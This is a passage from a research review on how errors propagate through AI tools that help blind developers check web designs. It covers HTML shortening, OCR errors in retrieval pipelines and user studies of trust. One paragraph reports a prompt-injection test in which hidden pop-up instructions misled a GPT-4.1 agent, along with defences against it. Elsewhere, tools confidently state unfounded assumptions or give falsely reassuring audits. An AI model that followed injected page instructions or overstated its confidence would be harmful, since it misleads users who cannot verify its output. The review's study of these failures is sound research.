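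Their program had set the style rules aside before splitting the page, so a model that changed a class name may not have had the rules that depended on it. But no model edited a whole page for comparison, so the experiment cannot show how much of the damage came from splitting. A design tool would at least need to supply each part with the rules that apply to its elements. Even then, a model with only one part could not check whether its colours matched the rest of the page.

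### How shortening removes the styling

An agent that has to click "Add to basket" doesn't need to know the button's colour, so programs that shorten pages often discard such information. Chundru's system cleans a page before a model plans a repeated task on it, and Wang and colleagues' system does so before a model writes a program to extract data. Both systems remove the page's style blocks, which may contain the rules a design tool has to assess.

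| Method | What it keeps | What a design review would lose |
|---|---|---|
| D2Snap, recommended settings | Controls, class names, central sentences | Styles written on single elements, and the `hidden` attribute |
| FocusAgent | Roles, labels and text from selected lines | Colours, fonts and spacing |
| Prune4Web | 20 controls with nearby text | Most of the page, including its layout |
| Vardanyan's trimming | Controls and the first five items of a long list | Colours, and any fault from the sixth item on |
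| Chundru's cleaning | Visible content and lasting class names | Style blocks, and class names such as `text-gray-400` |
| Wang and colleagues' first pass | Blocks of content with their class names | Style blocks, text after 500 characters, the middle of long lists |

Selecting the relevant lines is also harder for a design review. A program can search for words from the instruction "find the destination field", but "find text that is hard to read" could apply to any element on the page. The program would have to check the colours before selecting which lines to keep.

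A tool can shorten computed styles more suitably by grouping items that look the same. If 49 of 50 product cards match, the tool can describe them once and give the count. The remaining card, which has pale text, gets its own line, whereas a rule that keeps the first five items would probably drop it. None of these studies tested this approach.

### Whether larger windows are enough

Larger windows solve the simplest form of the problem, since a 140,000-token page can now fit without its last rules being cut off. But the cut at 72,000 tokens happened with a model that could accept far more. Replies also have their own limit, which Peters and colleagues give as 32,000 tokens for GPT-4.1, whose window is more than 1 million tokens. A tool can stay within the reply limit by asking only for the rules that need to change.

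A model may also be less accurate on a long input, even if all of it fits. Anthropic cautions that more context "isn't automatically better". Accuracy nearly doubled with Prune4Web, which seems to support this, but the model had only 3 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues note that long pages can also lead to truncation. GPT-4o's results on raw code show no sign of such a loss on the pages that fitted.

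Kerboua and colleagues' comparison of three models suggests that the effect depends on the model. Shortening the tree raised Qwen3-235B's success rate on the WorkArena benchmark from 27.0% to as much as 38.2%, but made no difference on WebArena. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell with the shorter input, from 56.7% to 52.7% on WorkArena and from 44.6% to 39.9% on WebArena. Most of its failures occurred because the selector had left out information the model needed. These models date from 2025 and worked with at most 40,000 tokens, so the results are weak evidence of how current models handle several hundred thousand.

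Kerboua and colleagues expect full pages to become the better choice as models improve. They cite Enomoto and colleagues (2025), who found that stronger models could benefit from full HTML, especially when given more room to reason, while weaker models made up more as the input grew. They still think shortening pages is useful for helping weaker models, saving money and improving security.

Shortening the input can considerably reduce the cost of a tool that runs each time the developer saves. At $2 per million input tokens, the price Kerboua and colleagues assume for GPT-4.1, sending 140,000 tokens costs $0.28. Fifty runs would cost $14, compared with about $2 if each run sent only the 21,000 tokens that remained after D2Snap.

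A page can contain hidden instructions aimed at the model, which creates a security problem. In one test, pop-ups with such instructions misled a GPT-4.1 agent 90.4% of the time. A warning in the prompt reduced this to 73.4%, and a warning combined with line selection reduced it to 1.0%. With both measures, the agent still completed only 2% of its tasks because the selector removed the whole pop-up from its input, including the button to close it. A developer who checks her own page faces less risk from such attacks, unless the page displays advertisements or comments from other people.

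## Experiments on whole pipelines with faulty input

A misread word or a missing CSS rule matters to a developer only if it changes the report she receives. Researchers can measure this effect in two ways. In fault injection, they add a known error to one step and compare the final output with the output of a run without it. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes this as a routine method in computing. In ground-truth substitution, they replace one step's output with the correct answer, such as a perfect transcript in place of the OCR text, and see how much the final result improves.

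Fault injection measures how much damage a particular error would do, but not how often that error occurs. Substitution measures how much damage a step's real errors are doing. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool gets 70 of 100 reports right, and 82 when it receives perfect transcripts. Better OCR alone could then add about 12 correct reports. OCR errors may also have affected the 18 reports that are still wrong, because correcting the transcript doesn't fix a report that another step also gets wrong.

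The most relevant experiments test retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a document collection for passages and a model answers from them.

### What an error rate leaves out

The character error rate counts every wrong character equally, and the word error rate does the same with words. In a text of 1,000 characters, fifty missing commas give a character error rate of 5%, while one wrong digit in a price gives 0.1%. The wrong digit is the more serious error because it could cost a customer money, while the missing commas would hardly bother anyone.

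Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, give a similar example with two errors of one letter each. A reader easily corrects "strategicallv", but has no way of knowing that the agency "ACFD" should be "AGFD".

A text-recognition engine with a lower error rate can still lead to worse answers. On blurred images in *Beyond OCR Accuracy* (2026), PaddleOCR had a character error rate of 0.42 and a rival engine 0.46, but language models answered 42.8% of questions correctly with PaddleOCR's text and 57.5% with the rival's. Two systems with the same error rate on clean text can also react differently to unusual text. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both misread 0.35% of the words in clean English text. When the researchers scrambled some of the words, both models also made more errors on the unchanged words around them, but the increase was over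 five times as large for one model as for the other.

The distribution of errors also matters. In *Syllable- and Word-Level Evaluation of Tibetan OCR* (2026), one conventional type of recogniser made half of its character errors in the worst tenth of the lines and read 28% of lines without error. Qwen3-VL spread its errors more evenly and read only 2% of lines without error.

Error rates are still useful as averages. In the same Tibetan study, results on three language tasks got worse as the error rate rose, with the largest decline in finding names. Nguyen and Zang tested a version of the character error rate that ignores case, spaces and punctuation, so the missing commas don't count as errors. Its correlation with readers' ratings of whole transcriptions was 0.93 in English, 0.90 in Vietnamese and 0.76 in Chinese. That makes it a reasonable guide for choosing an OCR engine, but a developer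 can't use it to determine whether the report on her own page is right.

### From OCR text to answers

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used both designs. Its benchmark, OHRBench, contains 8,561 page images from sources such as textbooks, contracts and newspapers, with corrected transcripts and 8,498 questions. Each OCR system's text went through three tests. The retrieval test measured how much of the evidence appeared in the two passages a search returned. The generation test gave the model the right page, so search errors could not affect the result. The overall test ran both stages. The last two columns are F1 scores out of 100.

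| Source of the text | Edit distance from the correct text | Retrieval | Generation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected transcript | 0 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.18 | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| MinerU | 0.24 | 50.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 0.28 | 55.8 | 35.8 | 29.6 |
| Marker | 0.28 | 56.6 | 35.9 | 29.5 |
| GOT | 0.27 | 45.4 | 27.8 | 24.6 |

The table omits a sixth system, Nougat, because its published overall score does not fit its scores on the separate types of question.

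Even the best system lost 10.8 points in retrieval, 6.4 in generation and 5.0 (14%) overall. Edit distance did not predict these losses well. By that measure, GOT's text was slightly closer to the original than Marker's, but its overall score was 4.9 points lower. GOT did particularly badly on questions that depend on joining paragraphs in the right order, scoring 7.1 in generation compared with Marker's 26.2.

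The pipelines scored only 36.1 overall even with perfect text, so most of the shortfall came from other steps. The answering models were small (7 or 8 billion parameters) and are now old.

Zhang and colleagues injected two kinds of noise. To create semantic noise, which is wrong content, they damaged page images with marks, watermarks and similar defects, then ran three OCR systems on them. One annotator adjusted the damage until another could no longer tell the altered pages from naturally poor ones. Formatting noise leaves the meaning intact but adds or removes commands for bold type and spacing, or changes a table's notation.

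When semantic noise affected the evidence for more than 60% of the questions, most search methods and models lost nearly half of their score. Formatting noise hardly changed scores on questions about plain text, but on questions about tables, formulas and charts it lowered retrieval scores by up to 12.7% and generation scores by up to 9.1%.

Using a larger model helped mainly with formatting errors. Compared with Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-72B answered correctly despite faulty text in a further 9.4% of cases with formatting noise, but only a further 3.5% with semantic noise. A capable model can ignore a stray formatting command, but there is little in the text to show that a plausible number is wrong.

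### Faults planted while the pipeline runs

OHRBench's errors were in the documents before the pipelines started, whereas Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, introduced faults into five RAG pipelines as they ran. Their program sits between a pipeline and the outside services it uses, and alters one message as it passes, so every later step uses the altered version. Two of the faults resemble truncation and misreading. In one, the program cuts the search query to its first half, and in the other, it misspells the most important name in the query.

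LLM judges that were not given the locations of the faults confirmed a fault at the intended step in 345 of 634 runs. Nearly all the damaged queries counted as faults, but the pipelines tolerated many of the other changes. For example, the answering model ignored some distracting passages. Naveed and colleagues selected 480 of these runs as a test set, favouring those with confirmed faults. In this set, 333 runs had at least one faulty step and 347 ended with a correct answer, so at least 200 runs reached a correct answer despite a faulty step.

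The same happened in 1,500 ordinary runs with no planted faults. At least one step was faulty in 551 of them, and 202 of those still produced a correct answer. Of the 357 wrong answers, 71% came from runs where a fault occurred before the final model wrote anything, so a developer who inspected only that model would often miss the fault.

Some of the answers may have been correct by luck. Naveed and colleagues describe a chatbot that correctly explains what GDPR stands for, although its search missed the relevant passage, because the answer came from the model's training. A page checker would recover from fewer faults this way, because a model's training can't supply the colour of a developer's footer.

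### Good recognition and wrong answers

Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, tested whether good recognition scores guarantee good answers. They ran ten OCR systems on InduOCRBench, a set of 570 documents chosen mainly for 11 difficult features. GPT-5 answered questions using the ten best passages that a search returned, and another model graded the answers. The table gives averages over the OCR systems.

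| Type of document | OCR accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Meaning carried by bold, underlining or colour | 82.9% | 52.8% |
| Watermarks | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Very high resolution | 78.8% | 85.2% |
| Low-contrast or patterned background | 77.4% | 88.7% |
| Historical books | 42.8% | 50.2% |
| Tables that continue across pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Very wide pages | 28.1% | 49.1% |
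| Very long pages | 23.6% | 42.6% |

The two columns measure different things, so the gap between them means little by itself, but the row rankings can be compared. Documents that convey meaning through visual style ranked second in the table for OCR accuracy but near the bottom for answer quality.

One contract set a deadline of sixty days and a penalty of $2,000 a day, with the earlier terms of ninety days and $5,000 struck through. The OCR text had every character right but omitted the strikethrough, so it read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The model's answer attributed the confusion to drafting errors.

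Sun and colleagues wrote the questions about visual style by hand, aiming them at underlined, bold or red text, and used GPT-5 to write the other types. The answers to the style questions depend on something that OCR discards, so the pipelines would probably have done better on ordinary questions about the same documents.

Substituting perfect text for the recognised text also showed where the losses arose. On documents whose meaning depends on formatting, PaddleOCR-VL, the best system on average, scored 10.6 points below perfect text in retrieval but 41.2 points below it in answer accuracy. The search had usually found the passage, but the formatting needed to understand it was missing. On very long pages, retrieval fell by 21.8 points and answer accuracy by 20.2, which suggests that the evidence often did not reach the model.

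The benefit of perfect text is uncertain because Sun and colleagues report answer accuracy with perfect transcripts as 100% in one analysis and an average of 89.8% in another. The lower figure fits the rest of the second analysis, where accuracy with OCR text was 73.5% and the gap was 16.2 points. On those figures, perfect text would recover about 16 of the 26 points between accuracy with OCR text and 100%, compared with 5 of 69 in OHRBench. The documents and scoring differ, but part of the contrast is probably due to the stronger answering model in Sun and colleagues' study. It makes fewer mistakes of its own, so reading errors account for a larger share of the total.

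Showing GPT-5 the retrieved pages as images raised its accuracy on style-dependent documents from 40.3% to 51.6%, but lowered its average accuracy across all document types from 73.5% to 52.9%.

### Searching images instead of OCR text

A pipeline can also search page images directly, without OCR at that step. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (Most, Winjum and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 4,196 documents from the US Department of Energy, which two annotators had sorted by legibility. The table shows how often the right document was among the first five results.

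| Condition | Image search | OCR with Nougat | OCR with Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital originals | 40.6% | 30.1% | 64.2% |
| Clean scans | 35.7% | 43.0% | 65.3% |
| Imperfect scans | 30.0% | 40.9% | 61.0% |
| Almost illegible | 31.1% | 30.1% | 59.3% |

OCR with Llama did best at every level, but its reading model had 90 billion parameters, while the image-search model had only 7 billion. Llama 3.3, which accepts only text, wrote the questions. If it wrote them from OCR output, that could also have favoured the OCR pipelines.

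The effect of the damage is hard to isolate because each row contains different documents. Without slides, Llama's score on digital originals dropped to 53.2%, below its score on almost illegible pages. A fault-injection experiment avoids this problem by damaging copies of the same pages.

On a second, cleaner test set, image search scored 66.7% and OCR-based search 40.6%, but the image-search model had trained on that kind of material. The study by Most and colleagues therefore provides good evidence that the choice of OCR engine matters, but not that OCR is generally better or worse than image search.

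### Imperfect OCR as a second reading

In *Do MLLMs Really Understand Low-Resource Khmer Documents?*, Thuon and Theang (2026) asked 370 questions about 62 Cambodian invoices, receipts and quotations, many with both Khmer and English text. They gave the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B either the document image alone or the image supplemented with uncorrected OCR text.

| Type of question | Image alone | With Tesseract | With PaddleOCR |
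|---|---|---|---|
| Names (70 questions) | 11.4% | 37.1% | 30.0% |
| Layout (78) | 67.9% | 73.1% | 64.1% |
| Total amounts (73) | 46.6% | 54.8% | 61.6% |
| All questions (370) | 51.9% | 61.9% | 61.6% |

With Tesseract's text, the model answered 26 of the 70 name questions correctly, up from 8, even though the OCR was far from perfect. Of the 50 questions with answers entirely in Khmer script, the model got none right from the image alone, 8 with Tesseract and none with PaddleOCR. Thuon and Theang also had the model transcribe the document itself before answering, which left overall accuracy at 51.1%. A separate engine probably helped because its mistakes differed from the model's.

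The OCR text also introduced errors. Thuon and Theang list "OCR noise propagation" among the failures they observed but do not count the cases. The drop on layout questions with PaddleOCR was only three questions, so it could easily be chance. Thuon and Theang also had no perfect transcripts, so they could not separate errors caused by misread text from mistakes the model made with correct text.

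### Well-formed output from damaged evidence

Many pipelines check only whether a step's output has the required format. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, tested how such a check responds when the evidence gets worse. The model GLM-5.2 processed 60 cases based on US consumer complaints in three steps: a decision, an audit of the evidence and decision, and an escalation step meant to recover from problems. Each case came in four versions: intact, compressed with loss of detail, with parts missing, and with conflicting information. Of 720 planned calls, 713 produced usable records.

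| Evidence | Well-formed decisions | Well-formed audits | Well-formed escalations | Audits with false assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 50.8% | 51.7% | 41.7% | – |
| Compressed | 85.0% | 80.0% | 71.7% | 3 of 48 (6.3%) |
| Parts missing | 58.3% | 68.3% | 53.3% | 2 of 41 (4.9%) |
| Conflicting | 79.3% | 88.1% | 62.7% | 1 of 52 (1.9%) |

Well-formed output was more common with damaged evidence in all nine comparisons, although the increases for missing parts could be due to chance. No result from damaged evidence was successful by Rahman's definition. Every well-formed audit of damaged evidence noted the damage, but none of the 112 well-formed escalations recovered from it.

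Rahman measures false assurance in two ways. The narrower measure, shown in the last column, counts well-formed audits that carried a false-assurance flag. The broader one counts all outputs that were well formed but unsuccessful. These made up 53% to 88% of outputs, depending on the step and the kind of damage.

The broader measure probably overstates the danger. It counted an output as successful only if the model had filled in a validity field as positive. That field was positive in every well-formed output from intact evidence and in none from damaged evidence, so an output that correctly reported inadequate evidence could count as a failure. The format was also unreliable, with about half of the outputs malformed even when the evidence was intact.

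The experiment still shows that checking the format cannot replace checking the evidence, for example by confirming that a page checker received the whole stylesheet.

### How far the results apply to web pages

The loss of visual style applies most directly to design review, which is largely about colour, size and emphasis. A tool that gave its model only OCR text would discard much of what it was supposed to judge. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OCR-Reasoning Benchmark*, found a similar limit on reasoning questions about images with text. The best model given only OCR text scored 33.3%, and the best given the image scored 46.8%, although these were different models. DesignChecker avoids losing visual style because it reads styles from the CSS.

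The losses from misread words apply less well to DesignChecker, because it gets its text from the HTML and because browser screenshots are cleaner than scanned paper. Long screenshots could still cause problems, since the very long pages in InduOCRBench include phone screenshots.

Text that OCR misses is more likely to affect a design review than the answer to a single question. Suppose OCR misses one of 40 text elements on a page. A question about one randomly chosen element has a 1 in 40 chance of concerning the missing one. A review has to cover all 40, so it is always incomplete. The high share of correct answers from faulty RAG runs therefore doesn't mean that a faulty page checker will produce complete design reports.

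### Several faults at once

No published experiment seems to combine OCR, colour-naming and length faults in one pipeline. InduOCRBench comes closest, with low contrast, colours that carry meaning and very long pages, but it tests these as separate types of document and does not test colour naming.

Testing each fault alone can miss the worst cases, because one step may protect the user from a mistake in another. For example, when OCR misses a pale grey paragraph with overlong lines, DesignChecker's contrast check can still alert the developer. But if a tool calculates contrast from shortened code that no longer includes the paragraph's colour rule, she gets no warning about either the contrast or the long lines. If the model also calls the text "dark grey" in its colour summary, she has even less reason to suspect a problem.

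To find such cases, researchers would have to test eight versions of every page: one with no fault, three with one fault each, three with two faults each and one with all three.

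## Evidence from tools in use and from their users

Researchers know which errors a pipeline contains in an experiment, because they planted them or have the right answers, but in everyday use they usually learn of an error only if somebody notices it. Studies of users can therefore describe how people catch mistakes, but not how many they miss. Counting the missed ones requires comparing a tool's output with an independent original.

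### What DesignChecker's user study can show

Huh and Pavel had eight developers edit two single-page blogs for up to 20 minutes each, one with DesignChecker and one with their usual methods. Six were totally blind, and the other two could perceive light and colour. The order of the pages and methods varied.

| Average per participant | Usual methods | DesignChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | 4.25 | 7.75 |
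| Issues resolved | 2.75 | 6.63 |
| Usefulness for finding issues (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.50 |
| Confidence in the finished page (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.38 |

The average of 6.63 seems to be a mistake, because the eight individual counts add up to 51, which gives 6.38. The gain is large either way, and seven of the eight participants resolved more issues with the tool. Some of the gain came from working longer, since everyone used the full 20 minutes with DesignChecker, while three participants stopped early when they used their own methods. One of those three explained, "I know something's wrong but I don't know what they are."

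DesignChecker's colour edits resolved an issue less often than its text edits did, in 14 of 20 cases compared with 27 of 28. A colour edit could fail because the advice was bad, because the developer preferred another colour, or because one issue needed two edits, and the counts don't separate these causes.

It is also unclear who decided whether an issue was resolved. Huh and Pavel mention recordings, the finished pages and logs of DesignChecker's own results, but no independent reviewers. If the tool's own checks decided this, a developer who followed a false warning would have improved her score. The confidence ratings have a similar weakness. One participant said that hearing that a second run showed an improvement would make them "so confident", but that report would come from the same tool.

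No participant mentioned an error in the feedback, but Huh and Pavel do not report how many there were. Suppose that all eight participants received some wrong feedback, and that each had the same chance p of noticing and mentioning it. The chance that nobody would do so is (1 − p)^8. This stays at or above 5% as long as p is no larger than

1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

Even in that case, the lack of any mention of errors is compatible with up to about 31% of users noticing them. The upper limit rises to 53% if only four participants met an error, and to 78% if only two did. The study therefore can't show that errors were rare, or that users would have noticed them.

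The short test pages almost certainly stayed within GPT-4's input limit, so any errors would have had other causes, such as faint text or colour names.

Outside the user study, Huh and Pavel recreated five websites made by blind or low-vision developers, followed DesignChecker's suggestions, and found that some caused new problems. On one page, the added padding pushed the words "Lost Password" onto two lines. The second report flagged the line break and suggested widening the text, but this conflicted with the padding and the line break remained. On another page, the suggested alignment left the design less balanced than the original. DesignChecker does not check balance, so a blind developer would have heard only that the alignment had improved.

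### How blind people catch mistakes

In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people, 25 of them totally blind, about apps that describe what a phone's camera captures. Before the interview, the researchers asked each person for three examples of output, ranging from one they trusted to one they doubted. All 26 used Microsoft's Seeing AI, and seven used Be My AI, which is built on GPT-4. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent for someone checking a web page.

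| Way of checking | Example from the interviews | For a web page |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Seeing AI called a shirt light blue, but its owner knew the lavender one by its fabric | None for colour |
| Trying it out | A school employee dialled the extension that Be My AI had read out and reached the counsellor | Making the edit and running the check again |
| Prior knowledge | A regular at a bar knew that it did not sell the brands in the description | Comparing a colour name with the value in the CSS |
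| A second app | Two apps disagreed on whether an object was a clock or a hat | Using a checker that works in a different way |
| A sighted person | A passenger asks the driver what colour a shirt is | Asking a colleague |

The phone call was a good test because the telephone system was independent of the app. Running DesignChecker again is a weaker test because the same fault can produce the same wrong verdict. When two apps disagree, the user learns that something is wrong but not which answer is right, and the person with the clock or hat never found out which it was.

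Some errors are obvious to users. Interviewees knew at once that "dot corn" in a web address meant "dot com" and that "Heetos" were Cheetos. Other errors sound normal. Seeing AI turned "10/01" into a deadline of October 1st when the form meant January 10th. It also read out the questions on a form without mentioning the blank spaces for the answers. A listener hears nothing odd when the blanks are left out, and neither does a developer when a checker skips a paragraph.

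Challenging the app's errors had mixed results. When the school employee told Be My AI that the extension was wrong, it apologised but did not give the right number. It described another interviewee's white cane as a "hiking pole", and still called it that when the interviewee asked whether it was a white cane.

Adnin and Das (2024), who interviewed 19 blind users of AI tools, describe a more useful exchange, in which asking for evidence revealed more than asking whether the tool was sure. Be My AI had described the dog in a sample picture as a Rottweiler and a guide dog. When one participant asked whether it was sure about the breed, it replied confidently. He then asked for proof that the animal was a guide dog, and Be My AI acknowledged that it had assumed so because the picture contained a white cane.

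### Trust where checking is hardest

Checking a tool's answers takes time, so people choose when to do it. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, summarises earlier research that found this choice depends on the stakes, whether a check is possible and how believable the answer seems. Believability is a poor guide when a mistake is fluently written.

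Adnin and Das's participants agreed that they should check anything to do with money or health, and anything they would publish, for example on a website. Yet they tended to play down the risk. Two thought ChatGPT was right about 90% of the time, and one put it at 99.999%. Even the sceptics tended to trust Be My AI's picture descriptions, partly because these were so detailed and partly because they valued not having to ask a sighted person. But the details can be wrong. For example, Be My AI told one woman that her raincoat had a pattern of hearts and stars, when it had clouds and raindrops.

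Participants also blamed themselves for bad descriptions, and usually suspected a bad photo first. In the sample picture, Be My AI kept swapping the objects in a person's left and right hands, and one participant wondered whether the upload had mirrored the image, which it had not. DesignChecker takes its own screenshot, so a developer couldn't blame a bad photo, but she might still suspect her own code before suspecting the tool.

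In *Everyday Uncertainty*, Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 blind screen-reader users and listed the tools' constantly changing capabilities among the difficulties, alongside errors and bias. A user who has learned what an app gets wrong may have to start again after an update.

In *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people and report that AI tools are beginning to replace requests for help, such as asking a relative to read a label. This gives people more independence, but it may also remove another safeguard, because a relative who no longer reads the label can't notice that the app misread it.

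Help from sighted people also has faults. Of the nine developers whom Huh and Pavel interviewed before building DesignChecker, eight asked sighted people to review their websites. One said that reviewers held back criticism to be nice, and that he couldn't tell whether their advice was good. Another didn't dare show his design to a sighted person and preferred feedback from something that wasn't human. For such a developer, a tool that makes some errors may still be better than sighted help.

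All of these interviews leave out mistakes that users never noticed. They are good evidence of how users check for mistakes, but they don't provide an error rate, and the apps of 2023 and 2024 have since changed.

### Fluent changes in a long document

The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* reports a test that did not rely on readers to notice errors. The Consortium, which works on accessible publishing, ran nine tools on a 317-page report by a Canadian public inquiry. Each comparison covered about 70,000 words, so the two million in the title is presumably the total for about 30 conversions.

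Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 initially seemed to get 3.34% of 70,000 words wrong, or about 2,300. Most of these apparent errors were faults in the reference text, which came from the text stored inside the PDF. The breakdown of these faults lists only about 660, so it is incomplete, although one fault may count as several words. When the testers checked the remaining differences against the printed page, they found only four places where Gemini had changed the text. One change turned the surname "Mae" into "Mac", and two others corrected mistakes in the printed report.

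An instruction to copy the text exactly reduced these changes to zero to two per run. The Consortium says no names changed in those runs, but its own list includes new spellings of two Mi'kmaq names. Other tools made more serious changes.

| Tool | Example | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | "denturist" became "dentist" | All seven runs |
| Mistral OCR | The place name Portapique became "Portuguese" | All five runs |
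| Equalify Reflow | "Highway 4" became "Highway 2" | One of five runs |
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | "11:30" became ":30" | Some of five runs |
| ABBYY FineReader 14 | "Utøya" became "Utoya" | With English only and with French added |

Some of Adnin and Das's participants checked an answer by asking the same tool again. That would probably expose Reflow's wrong highway number, because the other four runs had the right one, but it would not expose Marker's "dentist". A second tool is a better check, but only if it makes different mistakes. The report contained the typing error "theme" for "them", and every tool built on a language model corrected it in at least one test. Two such tools could easily produce the same word that was not on the page. FineReader, which has no language model, did not change the wording and made mistakes only with accented and other non-English letters.

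Four changed words in 70,000 would hardly matter to someone reading for the general meaning, but they could easily spoil a proofreading check.

### Digitisation errors that reach readers

The errors in the DAISY test's reference text also reached readers. A screen reader uses the text stored in the PDF, so a blind reader of the inquiry's report hears "COvID", "hal" for "hall" and "MassCasualtyCommission" as a single word, even though the page looks correct. The testers traced the faults to the PDF by extracting the text with a second program, which produced the same errors. Web pages should have this problem less often, because the browser draws the visible letters from the same text that the screen reader reads out.

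A digitisation error can also spread far from its source. In early 2025, the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" drew attention for appearing in scientific papers. In an article for The Conversation, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced it to two papers from the 1950s with text in columns. The digitising process had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The term later appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably because scanning electron microscopy is a real technique and the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

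By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the term. Snoswell and colleagues found that GPT-3 and some later models, including GPT-4o, would complete a suitable passage with it, while older models did not. This suggests that the models learned it from their training data. It does not show how much of the later spread came from the scanned papers and how much from the translation error, and someone who saw the term in a model's answer could not tell either.

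### Four routes to the user

In a design checker, an error can reach the developer as a false warning, a missing warning, a wrong description or a harmful edit. Researchers can measure false and missing warnings against expert audits. For *Evaluating the Feasibility of LLM-Based Automation of Manual WCAG Compliance Testing* (2026), van de Hoef, Smit and colleagues built a Chrome extension that uses a locally hosted version of Copilot to check accessibility rules that normally need human judgement. They tested it on two pages, already audited by experts, from the website of their university in Utrecht.

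| Result | First page | Second page |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty places in the code found | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| Precision (share of warnings that matched the audit) | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| Recall (share of the audit's issues reported) | 8.0% | 17.9% |
| Fully correct suggestions for a fix | 1 | 1 |

On the second page, about 41 of every 42 warnings had no match in the audit. Some of these warnings had a basis, since the extension often pointed to the right code but named the wrong rule. The pages may also have changed since the audit. Even so, a blind developer would have to investigate each warning and would seldom get a usable fix. The extension missed most of the issues the experts had found. Two pages are too few for a general error rate, and van de Hoef and colleagues describe the work as research in progress.

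*Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviews 33 studies, although its abstract says 38. In one of these studies, the rate of invented accessibility violations was 20.1% for Gemini and 69.9% for GPT-4o mini. When the models checked their own findings, OpenAI's o3-mini was 79% accurate, GPT-4o mini 34% and Gemini 30%. The study tested small, older models on handcrafted code and student projects, so these figures are not estimates for current tools.

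A developer can investigate a false warning by looking up the rule, inspecting the code or asking someone. A missing warning gives her nothing to investigate, and a list of passes can make her think nothing is wrong. In another study from the review, GPT-4o judged 45 images on a copy of a travel website. Its verdict was correct for 28 of the 29 images it failed, but for only 11 of the 15 it passed. The numbers are small, but in this study a pass was much less reliable than a fail. Two participants in Huh and Pavel's study found DesignChecker's list of passes useful for learning, and one said that it reinforced what they were doing right, which suggests that a false pass could reinforce a mistake.

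Wrong descriptions cause harm when the developer acts on them. One participant in Huh and Pavel's study, working without DesignChecker, changed a header's background to white to match the article below. The header's text was also white, so it disappeared. No AI description caused this, but a wrong colour name could lead to the same edit. Correct descriptions can also be useless to a blind user. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind users report that AI tools told them to click a green button or look at a screenshot, even after they had explained that they were blind.

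A tool that edits web pages directly can do harm without any decision by the user. In *LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation*, Yu, Ryskeldiev and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite shopping pages. Of 15 screen-reader users, 13 liked the fully rewritten version best. Its average rating was 5 out of 5, compared with 3.14 for the original. However, the paper's introduction gives the number of participants as seven, which fits these averages better than 15.

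During development, however, the rewriting sometimes dropped links to products, especially on long pages such as Amazon's search results. Yu and colleagues added a program that compared the new page with the old one and restored missing links. The extension displayed a rewritten page only if its similarity to the original exceeded 90%. Losing one product from a long page might barely lower that score. The users' ratings would not reveal the loss either, because a page with fewer products can be easier to navigate.

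A developer who makes the edit herself can stop a bad suggestion, but she may not. Chandrasekar, Couvillion and colleagues (2025), in *LLM impact on BLV programming*, watched five blind or low-vision developers work on two Python programs with planted errors. The developers could ask ChatGPT for help. Only one of the five tested whether the first program, a word-guessing game, gave correct feedback on guesses.

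In the second program, some planted errors made the code contradict its comments, the notes that explain what the code should do. For example, one line returned "False" when the correct value, given in the comment, was "True". ChatGPT wrongly suggested to one developer that a comment was misplaced, the only wrong suggestion that Chandrasekar and colleagues observed in the sessions. The developer deleted the comment and kept the faulty code, which removed a clue to the real error and led to a long search in the wrong direction.

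## Safeguards across the pipeline and how to test them

A developer who can't see her page depends on the tool to catch its own mistakes, or at least to report what it didn't check. Researchers tested two such safeguards in 2025 and 2026: comparing several answers and rechecking a page after each edit. The other safeguards below come from working systems or recommendations, and their benefit to users is largely unmeasured.

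### Comparing several answers

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a prototype in which three models each describe the same picture three times. Another model splits the nine descriptions into single claims, then writes a merged description and a summary of where the descriptions agree, where they conflict and what only some of them mention. Fifteen blind or low-vision people looked for unreliable claims about nine pictures, with three pictures in each of three formats.

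| | One description | List of nine | Summary and merged description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong or speculative claims flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The number of false alarms rose, but their share of all flags did not. Excluding matters of opinion, 22% of the flags were mistaken with one description, 20% with the list and 13% with the summary. Each picture required nine descriptions, plus the calls that merged them. Thirteen of the 15 participants found the plain list too much to take in with a screen reader.

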